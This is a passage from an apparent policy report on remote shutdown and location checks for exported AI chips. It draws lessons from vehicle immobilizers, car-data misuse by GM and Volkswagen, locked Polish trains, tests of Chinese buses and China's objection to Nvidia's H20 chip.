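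The attackers stopped people from driving without needing to send a command to any car. Intoxalock had about 6,000 customers in Connecticut and thought that 7–10% of them (420 to 600 people) had needed a calibration during the outage. It says 150,000 drivers use its devices every day. If the same share needed a calibration nationwide, the outage affected 10,500 to 15,000 people, although some got extensions in time. Semafor's *Breathalyzer cyberattack blocks US drivers* (2026) also put the number unable to drive in the thousands.

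An attack on Delta, a Russian alarm company, in January 2026 may have had worse effects. Customers said their cars had locked unexpectedly or would not unlock, and some said their engines had shut down while they were driving. The Record, which covered the attack in *Russian security systems firm Delta hit by cyberattack, services disrupted*, could not verify these reports. Delta blamed a hostile foreign state and admitted that its systems had failed to withstand the attack, but said most services were working normally.

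The two designs differ most when a server fails. Under command shutdown, lawful devices should keep running, though the controller temporarily can't stop stolen ones. If the reports from Russia are right, a badly designed system can also fail in other ways. Under expiring permission, lawful devices begin to stop as their permissions run out.

How many stop depends on the length of the permission and how early holders renew it. Suppose that every licence lasts *L* days, that holders renew when *r* days remain, and that renewals are spread evenly over time. If an outage lasts *D* days, and *D* is between *r* and *L*, then

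share of devices that stop = (*D* − *r*) ÷ (*L* − *r*)

No device stops in an outage shorter than *r*, the time left on a licence when it is renewed, and all of them stop in one longer than *L*, the full length of the licence. If holders of chips with Petrie's eight-day sample licences renewed only when the licences ran out, an outage as long as Intoxalock's would stop every chip. With 18-day licences, the same outage would stop about 44% of chips if holders renewed at expiry, and none if they renewed nine days early.

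This reserve also helps smugglers. After a regulator cut off a diverted chip, the chip would run for another nine to 18 days, compared with zero to 18 without it. The extra time is small if the chip has a useful life of four years. But Petrie's rule against hoarding licences would remove the reserve if a regulator applied the rule strictly. Letting each chip hold one spare licence would be safer.

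Even then, expiring permission would make the licensing office an attractive target. An attacker could threaten to keep it offline until the reserves ran out, and every lawful customer would have reason to want the ransom paid. Backup servers in several countries would help, as would sealed emergency licences stored at data centres, like the emergency codes that car lenders give to borrowers.

### Did secrecy protect car owners?

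In an electronic immobilizer, a chip in the car key uses a cipher, a mathematical procedure for scrambling messages, to prove to the car that it holds the right secret code. For years manufacturers kept many of these ciphers secret as well as the codes. Cryptographers have long advised against relying on a cipher's secrecy. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the secret code, because a code is easier to replace than a whole system.

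In 2005, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and RSA Laboratories worked out the secret cipher in a widely used Texas Instruments immobilizer chip and showed that its 40-bit codes were too short to be secure. Forty bits allow about 1.1 trillion codes, some 22 million times the minimum of 50,000 in the United Nations rules for electronic locks. But those rules were written with a thief at the car door in mind, and a computer can try codes far faster than a person can.

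The best-known dispute concerned Megamos Crypto, an immobilizer system in cars from Volkswagen, Audi, Porsche and several other makes. Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Barış Ege, researchers at Dutch and British universities, found serious weaknesses in it and planned to present them at a conference in August 2013. They had told the chip's manufacturer about the weaknesses months earlier. Volkswagen went to court, and in June 2013 the High Court in London ordered the researchers not to publish the full paper while the case continued. The judge thought publication would help car thieves and that this risk outweighed, for the time being, the researchers' freedom to publish. *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* appeared in August 2015, with one sentence removed by agreement.

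The court order probably kept the method from some thieves for two years. But a commercial product on sale since 2009 already contained the secret cipher, so a well-equipped criminal group could have studied it before the researchers did. The delay also kept owners from learning that they might need a steering lock or a tracker. Carmakers could use the time to choose better systems for new models, but replacing the immobilizer in cars already on the road was hardly practical.

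The Hyundai and Kia thefts are better evidence that secrecy helps, since they surged only after videos spread the method. Secrecy can keep out casual thieves, who will not do their own research. It is much weaker against professionals, and anyone trying to unlock thousands of smuggled AI chips will be a professional with a laboratory. Chip designers should therefore assume that their opponents will learn how the control works. They could publish the design for outside experts to test and keep only the cryptographic keys secret.

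The keys must also be replaceable. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of December 5, 2026, the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This is a good reason to build chips whose keys and signature schemes can change. Firmware makes such changes possible, but a chip can check that a replacement is genuine only by using a signature scheme it already trusts. If attackers break that scheme first, they can send their own replacements. Petrie's idea of using several kinds of security block, some without cryptography, would give a regulator a backup.

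### The security argument over the Chip Security Act

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, argues that the early versions of the Chip Security Act, from 2025, would make the chips they cover less secure. Manufacturers would sell the same chips at home and to allies, so an attacker who found a flaw in the location mechanism might locate chips in military systems or critical infrastructure. The mechanism might also give attackers a way to disable chips. The group points out that the Senate version asked officials to study ways "to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and it fears that a location requirement would lead to a kill switch.

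Supporters reply that ping-based verification gives no access to a chip's work and no power to stop or slow it. The CAIS Action Fund describes software that confirms a chip's position to within about 50 miles, using channels through which chips already prove their identity.

Supporters of location checks have the better argument about disablement. CISA warned that an attacker could use a SinoTrack device to cut a vehicle's fuel only "where supported", meaning where the tracker could control the fuel pump. An attacker who hijacks a tracker with no connection to the pump can locate the car but can't stop it. Likewise, an attacker who hijacked a chip's location check couldn't disable the chip, provided that the check's software had no control over the rest of the chip. Outside experts would need to test that separation, because new software can contain mistakes that give an attacker more access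 than its designers intended.

The objection about location data is stronger. A 50-mile circle reveals little about a chip in a large city, but may reveal more if there is only one big data centre nearby. The CAIS Action Fund says companies would hold the data and tell the government only about suspected diversion. But the June 2026 text would also allow a government register of exported chips. A break-in could then expose the whole register, while intercepting a single ping would expose only one chip. The exemption for chips in the United States partly addresses the group's worry about American military systems, but not its worry about allies' systems.

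Both sides also argue about the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, published a flaw that let users encrypt their messages while preventing the government from reading them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrongly says the flaw allowed unauthorised access through the government's back door. The flaw is a better example of users escaping a control than of outsiders seizing one. The CAIS Action Fund replies that Clipper needed new hardware, could expose private messages and relied on a secret algorithm, none of which applies to a ping. That is a fair answer for location checks, but hardware off-switches would have more in common with Clipper, since they too would build an outside keyholder's authority into the chip.

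Location checks also carry security risks. They can expose where chips are, and they could fail if a smuggler extracted a chip's key. If a landmark server failed, lawful chips would go unverified for a few days but keep running, and the regulator could wait. It is shutdown that creates the risks of an attacker halting thousands of data centres, a server failure stopping lawful work, or lost signing keys leaving chips permanently useless. The group's concern about old chips that nobody maintains applies to both mechanisms, but a neglected off-switch might stop a hospital's computers, whereas a neglected location check might leak a chip's position.

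A chip without a kill switch could still be disabled remotely. Nvidia, which publicly opposes kill switches, already signs the firmware that its chips load, and anyone who stole its signing key could write firmware that disabled them. The attacker would still have to get the firmware onto the chips, and data centres can test an update on a few machines before installing it on the rest. If a kill switch acted on commands immediately, data centres would have no such chance to catch a harmful command.

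## How has vehicle location data been used and misused?

A company that can locate a car can seriously harm the driver, even if it can't stop the car. In the worst cases so far, the people who misused location data already had access to it.

### Lenders' trackers

Many starter interrupters also contain a location tracker. In 2017 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, asked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to act against companies that use these devices. EPIC alleged that the companies "monitor borrowers' real-time location", use geofencing to keep borrowers within set boundaries, and disable cars in remote or dangerous places. The bureau's later case against USASF concerned wrongful lockouts and billing and did not address tracking.

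Lenders have some reason to limit where a borrower can take a car, since a car that has left the area is harder to repossess. But location data doesn't show why the borrower left. *The Vehicle Monitoring and Collection Technology Era* (Elvy, 2024) describes the case of a woman who fled to a shelter to escape her abusive husband. The shelter was outside the "four-county radius" allowed by her loan agreement, so the lender located the car and had it towed. The lender only wanted its collateral, but locating the car also revealed where the shelter was, and she feared that her husband could find out from the towing company.

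The equipment can also stay in the car after the loan is paid off. Elvy describes a Georgia man whose interrupter left him stranded at night in 2022, two years after he says he paid off the car. A tracker left in a car could likewise keep reporting its location.

### How General Motors sold its drivers' data

OnStar, the General Motors service that finds stolen cars, also supplied data for a business that drivers knew little about. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission announced its first case over data from connected cars, against GM, and it finalised a settlement a year later. GM neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no court has tested them.

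According to the FTC's *Complaint*, since 2018 GM had recorded the positions of millions of cars every three seconds from the moment the driver turned on the ignition. At that rate, someone who drives for an hour a day produces about 438,000 readings a year. GM stored coordinates to six decimal places, a precision of about 11 cm, along with speed, direction and time. From 2019 an identifier tied each trip to a particular car. The commission's staff could follow one car as it circled a hospital parking garage.

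GM first collected this data from selected cars for its own purposes. By 2018 it listed "data monetization" as the main purpose in its internal privacy assessments. It expanded the programme from about 500,000 cars to nine million because a contract with a buyer required it. The buyer was either Wejo, a British data company, or Jacobs, an American consulting firm that bought Wejo's assets in 2024. With GM's approval, Wejo and Jacobs licensed the data to others for uses such as planning roads, measuring the audience for outdoor advertising and choosing sites for shops.

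A second set of data came from Smart Driver, an OnStar feature that awarded drivers badges for their driving habits. GM sold records of hard braking, speeds over 80 mph and seat belt use to Verisk and LexisNexis, which compile reports on consumers for insurers. Many drivers learned of the sales only when an insurer raised their premium or refused to cover them.

Drivers usually enrolled at the dealership by tapping through a series of screens. One screen combined Smart Driver with alerts about tyre pressure and oil changes, and drivers could only accept or decline them together. GM told dealers to describe Smart Driver as a maintenance notification. Customers who tried to refuse OnStar's terms altogether saw a warning about losing automatic crash response. The privacy statement mentioned sharing data with business partners, but not the readings every three seconds or the names of the buyers.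 One driver who objected to the sale of the data told GM, "When I signed up for this, it was so OnStar could track me."

GM earned little from selling driver data for a company of its size. The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) puts GM's income from Verisk and LexisNexis at about $20 million nationwide. Elvy cites an estimate that GM's in-car subscriptions brought in over $2 billion in 2021. GM therefore risked its customers' trust in OnStar for an amount equal to about 1% of that year's subscription income.

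The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans GM for five years from giving location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies. For most other uses, GM must get separate consent for each unrelated feature, on a notice separate from any privacy policy. It must collect no more than each purpose requires, publish a schedule for deleting the data, and let drivers turn off location collection if the car has the technology. It may not make the product worse for a driver who refuses, unless the feature needs the data. GM also had to delete most of its old data and ask the data's buyers to do the same.

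Insurers and the data industry wanted the FTC to drop the five-year ban, arguing that it would harm consumers and limit competition in insurance based on driving habits. The FTC (2026) replied that GM had misled its customers, and that drivers who want a discount based on their driving can still send their data directly to an insurer through an app. That answer seems right, because a driver who installs an insurer's app knows who will receive the data.

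### The Volkswagen exposure

Unlike GM, which chose to share its data, Volkswagen's software subsidiary, Cariad, exposed its data by accident. In December 2024, Spiegel and the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, disclosed that outsiders could have read movement data from about 800,000 electric cars. heise online's *Stored in the cloud* reports that for 460,000 of them the data was precise enough to reveal how the drivers lived. Positions for Volkswagen and Seat models were accurate to within ten centimetres, and some records could be linked to owners' names, addresses and phone numbers.

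According to Motor1, the data covered 35 electric Hamburg police cars, as well as the cars of intelligence employees and of people driving to the US air base at Ramstein. A foreign intelligence service could have used it to find out who worked at a secret building and where they lived. A blackmailer could have looked for cars that often stopped outside a brothel or an addiction clinic.

Cariad closed the security gap within hours of hearing from the club. It said it had found no sign that anyone else had obtained the data, though its analysis was not yet complete. Only cars whose drivers had signed up for online services were affected, according to Techzine's *Volkswagen data breach highlights major privacy risks*.

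Cariad said it collected the data to improve batteries and their software. That might justify recording temperatures, charging habits, distances driven and perhaps the local climate, but it is hard to see why it would require recording where a car was parked to within ten centimetres. Better security would have prevented this exposure, and Cariad could also have limited the harm from any exposure by collecting less data.

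### Abusive partners

An abusive partner can track a car with the carmaker's app if the account is in his name. California's legislature found that abusers also use these apps to start the car, lock its doors, stop it charging or sound its horn. They can see the car's past trips as well as its live location, and the victim may not know that the car has an app. Security measures don't prevent this, because the abuser has a valid password and the carmaker regards him as the customer.

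The Markup's *Car Tracking Can Enable Domestic Abuse* (2024) quotes a letter from the sponsors of a California bill, which said that domestic abuse survivors who asked carmakers to cut off an abuser's remote access to their car were "routinely being denied". The bill, *SB-1394 Access to connected vehicle service* (2024), became law that September. Since July 2025, carmakers have had to end another person's access within two business days of a driver proving legal possession of the car with a title or court order. They can't charge for this or ask for the account holder's permission. If both partners are on the title, a court order giving the car to one of them takes precedence.

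Two days is a long time for someone who is fleeing, so the law also requires a switch inside the car that disables location access immediately, without a password. The account holder gets no alert, and only someone in the car can turn access back on. The switch requirement has applied since July 2026 to existing cars that can receive the switch in a software update, and will apply to new cars from 2028. From 2028, new and existing connected cars must also show the people inside when someone outside is using the connection.

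A thief could use the same switch, but the law's definition of location access excludes access by the carmaker, so the carmaker may still be able to help the police find a stolen car. For the same reason, the switch doesn't prevent the kind of sale GM was accused of. It only protects the driver from people with an account, so California has to rely on its privacy laws to limit what the carmaker does with her data.

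### Which limits worked?

GM's privacy promises did not stop it from selling customers' location and driving data. According to California's attorney general, GM's own policy stated that the company did not sell this data, and an internal programme required it to tell customers who might receive their data.

Restricting what buyers can do with the data has the best evidence behind it. GM sold Californians' records along with everyone else's, but this did not raise their premiums, probably because state law forbids insurers to use driving data to set rates. A ban on resale should also help, by reducing how much data companies collect. GM expanded its tracking to nine million cars to satisfy a contract, and would have had little reason to do so if it could not sell the data. The federal order is too recent to show whether GM's behaviour has changed.

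The Volkswagen exposure shows that storing less precise locations can limit the harm from a leak. One mistake exposed data from all 800,000 cars, but only 460,000 had positions precise enough to reveal a driver's daily life. Deleting data sooner would have helped in the GM case, since California's attorney general alleges that the company kept data long after OnStar needed it and then sold it. In May 2026, GM agreed to pay California $12.75 million, subject to court approval, in the state's first case over keeping and using more data than necessary.

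Under separate custody, the person who wants a location does not receive it. When a car is reported stolen, GM gives its position to the police, not the owner, so an owner who falsely reports a theft to find a partner who has left will not get her address from OnStar this way. But GM applied this rule only to theft recovery, while the same cars' positions went to Wejo every few seconds.

### What would a chip check disclose?

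A chip has no privacy interests of its own, and a check that only shows which country it is in reveals far less than GM's data did. The federal order doesn't count a car's position as location data if it is no more precise than a circle 1,850 feet (about 560 metres) in radius. The CAIS Action Fund describes a ping that places a chip within about 50 miles, a radius some 140 times as large.

Location data from AI chips is sensitive in aggregate. One chip's reply to a ping reveals almost nothing, but suppose a cloud company in Malaysia has 20,000 chips answering pings in March and 50,000 in June. A competitor with the complete record could learn how fast the company is growing and perhaps when it will have spare capacity to sell cheaply. If the customer were a defence ministry, a hostile state could learn how much computing power the ministry has and roughly where it is.

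The main ways of checking location disclose different things to different people:

| Method | What it discloses | Who learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Ping check | Which chip replied, when, and how far away it can be | Whoever runs the landmark server |
| Monitoring software | An estimated location, plus how busy the machines are and their condition | The chip's seller and the customer |
| On-site inspection | The exact address, serial numbers and layout of the racks | The inspector, and possibly a government database |
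| Return request for a single chip | That the chip was close enough to arrive by the deadline | The office that receives it |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ping checks as "not invasive" and on-site inspections as "invasive". Video inspections fall between the two, because the inspector sees the server room without entering it. Before an on-site inspection, the company would hand over its export licence, a list of serial numbers and a map of its racks. Inspectors would then take photographs marked with the time and place, and upload them to a BIS database.

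These ratings describe the access a checker needs, but the frequency of checks also matters. An inspector sees a great deal in one day. Each check by a landmark reveals little, but repeated checks could build up a record over years. The database of photographs might be the most dangerous if it leaked, because it would combine details of many companies' data centres.

Monitoring software can reveal more about how a company uses its chips than a ping can. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, once optional and now compulsory for some foreign cloud companies, sends data about each machine to a service that Nvidia hosts. The software shows customers how heavily they are using their chips and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, also monitors power use and temperature. A sudden rise in all of these could suggest that a company has begun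 a large training run. Nvidia negotiates prices with these customers, so they have reason to ask which of its employees can see the data. They can at least inspect the program that sends it, because Nvidia has made that part open source.

Nvidia has also changed the purpose of Fleet Intelligence. In 2025 it presented the software mainly for finding faulty chips and using the rest efficiently, and it now uses it against smuggling as well. Unlike GM, Nvidia announced the change. But a cloud company that depends on Nvidia for chips may find it as hard to refuse as a driver at a dealership did.

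The return request discloses the least about a data centre, because inspectors would never see the building. BIS would pick a chip at random and give its owner, say, 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If a company had secretly sold 10% of a large fleet, 30 requests would have about a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>). BIS would still need a register of who owns which chip, and the owner would have to pull working chips out of its servers.

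### Do the supporters' privacy claims hold up?

The CAIS Action Fund, in *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, claims that ping checks protect privacy "without enabling government surveillance" because companies, not the government, would prove where the chips are. That is fair for a single ping but less so for the bill, because the June text allows a government register. The group also argues that location checks are feasible because chips already transmit a huge amount of data about temperature and power consumption, which may be true but does little to ease privacy concerns.

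In another paper supporting the bill, the American Security Fund and GeoComply (2026) call timing checks "non-intrusive". GeoComply sells location technology, so it could profit from a law that requires location checks. But the paper is right that adding servers narrows down a chip's position.

The precision of a ping check can change after the chip is made. A regulator could begin by checking only the country and later add servers to locate the chip more precisely, without changing the chip or asking its owner. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmarks near places with a high risk of diversion, which is a good reason to add servers there. A promise to check only the country therefore needs a rule about what the operator may calculate and keep.

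One such rule would be to store only the date and whether the chip passed. The landmark could delete the exact timing of each successful check within a day or two and keep the timings of failed checks for investigators. Similarly, the GM order exempts precise positions from its restrictions if GM uses them only to work out a coarse location and deletes them within 48 hours.

Keeping location data and owners' names in separate organisations would also help. The operator of the landmarks needs to know which chip replied, but not who owns it. A different body could hold the list of owners and look up a name only after a failed check. A thief would then have to break into both organisations to map a company's fleet. CSET's plan for a certified third party to run the servers allows this separation, as long as the same organisation does not also keep the list of owners. Avellar and Grunewald would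 have chip makers run the landmarks, which is worse for privacy because a manufacturer already knows many of the buyers.

There will be pressure to use the records for other purposes. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the same methods could help monitor future international agreements on AI. That might be a very good use, but it isn't what a company agreed to when it accepted a check against smuggling. A law could require the government to ask Congress, or at least notify the owners, before using the records for a new purpose.

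Consumer privacy law is unlikely to supply these limits for chip owners. The GM order protects people who drive their own cars but excludes vehicles that businesses and governments use. A data centre is a business customer, so its protection would have to come from the Chip Security Act, the rules that follow it or the contract of sale.

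## Will buyers trust equipment that a maker or a foreign state can switch off?

Many buyers already accept vehicles that a company might be able to stop remotely, usually because those vehicles are cheaper or better than the alternatives. Governments are warier, especially when the maker is in a rival country. Whether chip controls would drive customers away is harder to predict, because most of the evidence comes from China, which had other reasons to stop buying American chips.

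The vehicle cases people cite in this argument differ widely. Some machines stopped because of a remote command or a software lock. Others stopped for reasons nobody has established. Some have never stopped, but their owners have learned that the maker might be able to stop them.

### Stolen harvesters and locked trains

In spring 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from Agrotek, a John Deere dealership. Some travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves could not start the harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. Fylyppov and Lister reported this for CNN in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, relying on one unnamed contact in Melitopol for the details.

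Some evidence supports that account. DW reported that the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad, whose equipment was also in the haul, said publicly that the machines had a remote lock. It is less clear who gave the command. The trade magazine Farm Equipment credits the dealer, while The Drive noted that the reports did not identify anyone.

It matters to other buyers whether the dealer or the manufacturer locks the machines. A dealer that locks its own stolen stock is acting against a thief, much like a driver with an immobilizer, but a manufacturer that locks machines on its own judgement could do the same to a customer. Cory Doctorow, a writer and digital rights campaigner, made this objection in Pluralistic's *About those kill-switched Ukrainian tractors* (2022), warning that anyone could do to farmers what John Deere had done to the looters. Farmers were already in dispute with the company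 over its software licence, which bars them and independent mechanics from modifying their machines.

CNN's contact said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and that the thieves could still sell the harvesters for parts.

The Polish train case is closer to what Doctorow feared, because the locked machines belonged to paying customers. Impuls trains made by the Polish company Newag would not start, often after an independent firm had serviced them. One such firm, SPS, hired the security research group Dragon Sector to find out why. According to Rollingstock World, the group reported undocumented code that locked a train when it was in an independent workshop or after it had travelled a million kilometres. Poland's national computer emergency team found the group's conclusions credible. The dispute with one regional operator involved 11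 trains, Railway Technology reports.

Newag denies sabotaging the trains and has called the allegations slander and part of a competitor's campaign, according to The Tech Tribune. It sued SPS and the researchers for defamation and copyright infringement, asking for about €1.4 million, and the case opened in August 2024. SPS prepared a counterclaim for the time the trains had stood idle, and Poland's competition authority and prosecutors also took up the matter.

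During the lawsuit Newag accepted that the researchers had not modified the trains' software, according to an article reposted on mjd.id.au (2024). This makes it hard to argue that the researchers planted the code, but it doesn't show who wrote it. Newag's technicians also unlocked some of the trains. When a journalist asked how, the company said only that they had restored the integrity of the trains' diagnostic systems. No court appears to have ruled on who was responsible.

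If the researchers are right, each train compared its position with a list of places and locked itself without receiving a command. A region-locked AI chip would work the same way. The railways had bought the trains without knowing about any lock, so they could not refuse it, negotiate over it or plan for it to go wrong. A chip buyer who reads about this case will want outside experts to look for hidden controls, as well as the seller's promise that it has disclosed them all.

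### The Porsches in Russia

In late November 2025, hundreds of Porsche owners in Russia found their cars would not start. Rolf, a large Russian dealership group, traced the problem to the factory-fitted alarm, which had lost its satellite connection, and said any model could be affected. Dealers got some cars running again by resetting or disabling the alarm.

Porsche had stopped deliveries to Russia in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, so some owners suspected that the company or a Western government had disabled the cars. A Rolf representative said that deliberate interference was possible, but nobody published evidence of it. A failed server, an expired service contract or jamming could also have cut the connection. The case doesn't show that a carmaker punished drivers for their government's actions, although some people retell it that way.

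The incident does show how a technical failure can damage trust. If Rolf's diagnosis is right, the alarm treated a lost connection as a sign of theft, so the cars behaved as if their permission had expired. An owner in Moscow had no way to tell whether that was an accident or a sanction. A data centre operator whose licences failed to arrive during a diplomatic dispute would face the same uncertainty, and the controller would find it hard to prove that it hadn't withheld them deliberately.

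### The Norwegian bus test

Norwegian officials worried about remote control of vehicles before they tested any buses. In March 2025, Kollektivtrafikkforeningen (2025), the Norwegian public transport association, wrote that the country's National Security Authority had cited the Melitopol harvesters, which were shut down after Russians looted them, as an example of what a manufacturer could do. The example became an argument for caution about Chinese buses.

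Later that year Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two buses inside a mountain to cut them off from outside signals. One was a new electric bus from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could reach its bus's battery and power controls over the mobile network, for software updates and diagnostics. In theory, the company could use this access to stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive software updates remotely. The cameras were not connected to the internet, so Ruter found no risk that they were sending out pictures.

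Ruter did not find that Yutong had ever stopped a bus or planned to. In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company calls remote control "technically impossible", saying that the unit that communicates with the outside world has no physical connection to the steering, brakes or propulsion. It adds that remote updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort features, the interface and diagnostics.

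These accounts conflict, since a connection to the power controls could stop a bus even if the steering and brakes could not be controlled remotely. Ruter's claim is stronger than a manufacturer's description of its own product because Ruter tested an actual bus. But it tested only one Yutong bus, and models may differ between countries.

Because the bus had only one link to the outside world, Ruter could isolate the bus or delay incoming updates long enough to inspect them. It began putting both measures in place and tightened the security requirements for future purchases. Ruter also warned that the next generation of buses would be harder to protect because their systems would be more closely integrated.

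A data centre could defend itself against a shutdown command in the same way, but not against permission that expires. That lack of defence is a serious drawback for a buyer who worries about a foreign government. Location verification falls between the two. A chip behind a firewall would keep working, but its owner might have to explain why it had stopped responding to pings.

### What other countries did about the buses

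The Copenhagen-area transport authority Movia had 469 Chinese-made buses, 262 of them from Yutong. In September 2026 it published a review it had commissioned from the consultancy EY. According to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026), Movia concluded that it had no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk than others. EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test the buses, so its review cannot settle the disagreement between Ruter and Yutong. Movia still planned to ask for clearer contract terms on remote access and updates.

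RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, reports that the British inquiry ended in January 2026 with the view that someone could technically disable the buses remotely. But *Buses* (Lightwood, 2026), a transport minister's written answer, indicated in March that officials were still investigating. In May the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, told a parliamentary committee that the risk was under control. According to *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (Beyond the Vote, 2026), she said that mechanics update these buses in a workshop, not remotely. England had just over 600 Yutong buses, about 2% of all its buses but 12% of its electric ones.

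Norway's transport ministry writes in *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (Samferdselsdepartementet, 2026) that remote access is a weakness of modern buses in general, whether or not they are electric or Chinese. It considers a direct Chinese cyberattack on Chinese-branded vehicles unlikely. It is more concerned that, without new measures, about 60% of Norway's buses could by 2033 come from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation. One attack or trade dispute could then put much of the fleet out of action. In a war, Norway would also need its buses to evacuate civilians and move soldiers.

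In August 2026 the ministry proposed guidance rather than a ban. The guidance says that a substantial share of buses should come from countries with which Norway cooperates on security, and that buyers should avoid relying on one or a few makers. The ministry also proposed letting local authorities set aside the zero-emission rule for city buses where security requires it. The consultation ran until November 19. Norway might accept some diesel buses to become less dependent on China, which suggests how much a government may give up to reduce its dependence on a supplier it doesn't fully trust.

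### Did the fear cost Yutong sales?

Yutong sold 17,149 buses abroad in 2025, about 22% more than the year before. Kok (2026) reports in *China’s bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over* that the company's foreign revenue exceeded its domestic revenue for the first time. These figures are weak evidence of the effect of Ruter's test, which came out in late October. Transport authorities usually order buses months ahead, so most buyers had decided before they could have heard of the test.

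Later decisions are more useful evidence of whether buyers trust such equipment. Singapore already had 20 Yutong public buses and is going ahead with 100 more, which are due to enter service in stages from the end of 2026. In January its transport ministry said that manufacturers had assured it that the existing electric buses had no remote-command capability, and that independent technical assessments were under way. The ministry evidently wanted outside evidence as well as the assurance.

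Price helps explain why buyers stay with Chinese suppliers. Movia estimated in August 2025 that choosing European instead of Chinese electric buses in future tenders would cost it 13–26 million Danish kroner a year (roughly $2–4 million). The European buses would also have worse battery warranties and arrive later. A buyer might decide that a firewall and a better contract are a cheaper response to a risk that has never materialised.

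The cases so far suggest that fear of remote shutdown more often changes the terms on which people buy than stops them from buying. But the evidence covers about a year, during which China and its European customers were at peace. A single deliberate shutdown could quickly change buyers' decisions.

### What an owner loses when the seller keeps a connection

In *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008), the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain wrote about "tethered appliances", such as digital video recorders, which stayed under their maker's control after the sale, unlike ordinary personal computers, on which owners could run almost any software. He worried that courts and governments would find uses for this control that neither the maker nor the buyer had planned.

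One of his examples was a patent dispute between TiVo and EchoStar, two American companies that supplied video recorders. In 2006 a federal court in Texas ordered EchoStar to disable the recording function in most of the infringing machines already in customers' homes. An appeals court suspended the order, but the case showed that a judge could order a company to disable a product people had already paid for. Before tethering, a court could block further sales of an infringing product, but collecting millions of recorders from customers' homes would hardly have been practical.

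In another example, the FBI obtained court orders requiring a company to listen to a car's occupants through a microphone installed for emergency calls. In 2003 an appeals court ruled against the FBI because the eavesdropping kept the emergency service from working properly. On that reasoning, the eavesdropping might have been lawful if the emergency service had kept working.

The best-known case came in July 2009, a year after Zittrain's book, when Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindle e-readers. It had learned that the company selling those editions did not have the American rights. Amazon refunded the price, but a high school student lost the use of the notes he had made for a class and sued. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, apologised, and the company settled. It promised not to delete books from American customers' devices except in cases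 such as an unpaid bill, harmful software or a court order.

Amazon had a legal reason to take the books back, and customers got their money back. People were still troubled because they had thought of the books as theirs. A bookshop that sold a pirated paperback by mistake would not send someone into the customer's house to remove it.

The American legal scholars Chris Hoofnagle, Aniket Kesari and Aaron Perzanowski extended the argument to other consumer goods in *The Tethered Economy* (2019). Owners can normally use, repair, lend and resell what they bought without asking the seller. A tethered product can take away some of that freedom, and the seller can change the terms later. Buyers also struggle to compare such products, because their value depends on how the seller behaves for years after the sale.

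These critics accept that tethers have benefits, such as letting a seller add features and fix security flaws or dangerous defects without a recall. Zittrain conceded that people had good reason to want locked-down devices, because open computers were full of viruses. Drivers likewise pay for OnStar, which can block a car's ignition, because they expect GM to use that power against thieves.

In the settlement over the deleted books, Amazon promised to restrain itself but had to make an exception for court orders. Anyone selling chips abroad faces a similar difficulty. Nvidia could promise a customer in Riyadh or Paris that it would never stop a chip to collect a debt or win a price dispute, but it could not credibly promise to disobey an order from the American government. A foreign buyer therefore has to judge American politics over the life of the chip as well as Nvidia's character.

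### China's objection to the H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful AI chip, for sale in China under American export rules. The US government blocked those sales in April 2025 and reversed its decision in July. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor security risks" in the chip. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could track their users' location or be disabled remotely.

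Nvidia denied that the H20 had any backdoor. Nobody has published evidence that the chip had a tracking or shutdown function, and the Chinese regulator did not release a technical analysis. The Norwegian bus case also involves a feared capability that the maker denies, but the evidence there is stronger because Ruter tested a bus and described what it found.

The regulator's concern had some basis, however. Members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in May, and researchers had been publishing designs for location checks and off-switches. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether a company subject to American law had already built such a feature.

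Nvidia's reported revenue from the H20 then fell by almost 99%. It was $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the American ban took full effect, and about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, after sales had become legal again. Bloomberg reported in August that Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work.

The fall had causes other than fear of a kill switch. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said geopolitical issues and growing competition in China had kept large orders from coming in. Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security warning is a convenient way to encourage them. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a different Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. This suggests a broader policy against dependence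 on Nvidia, which might have continued even if an inspection had cleared the H20.

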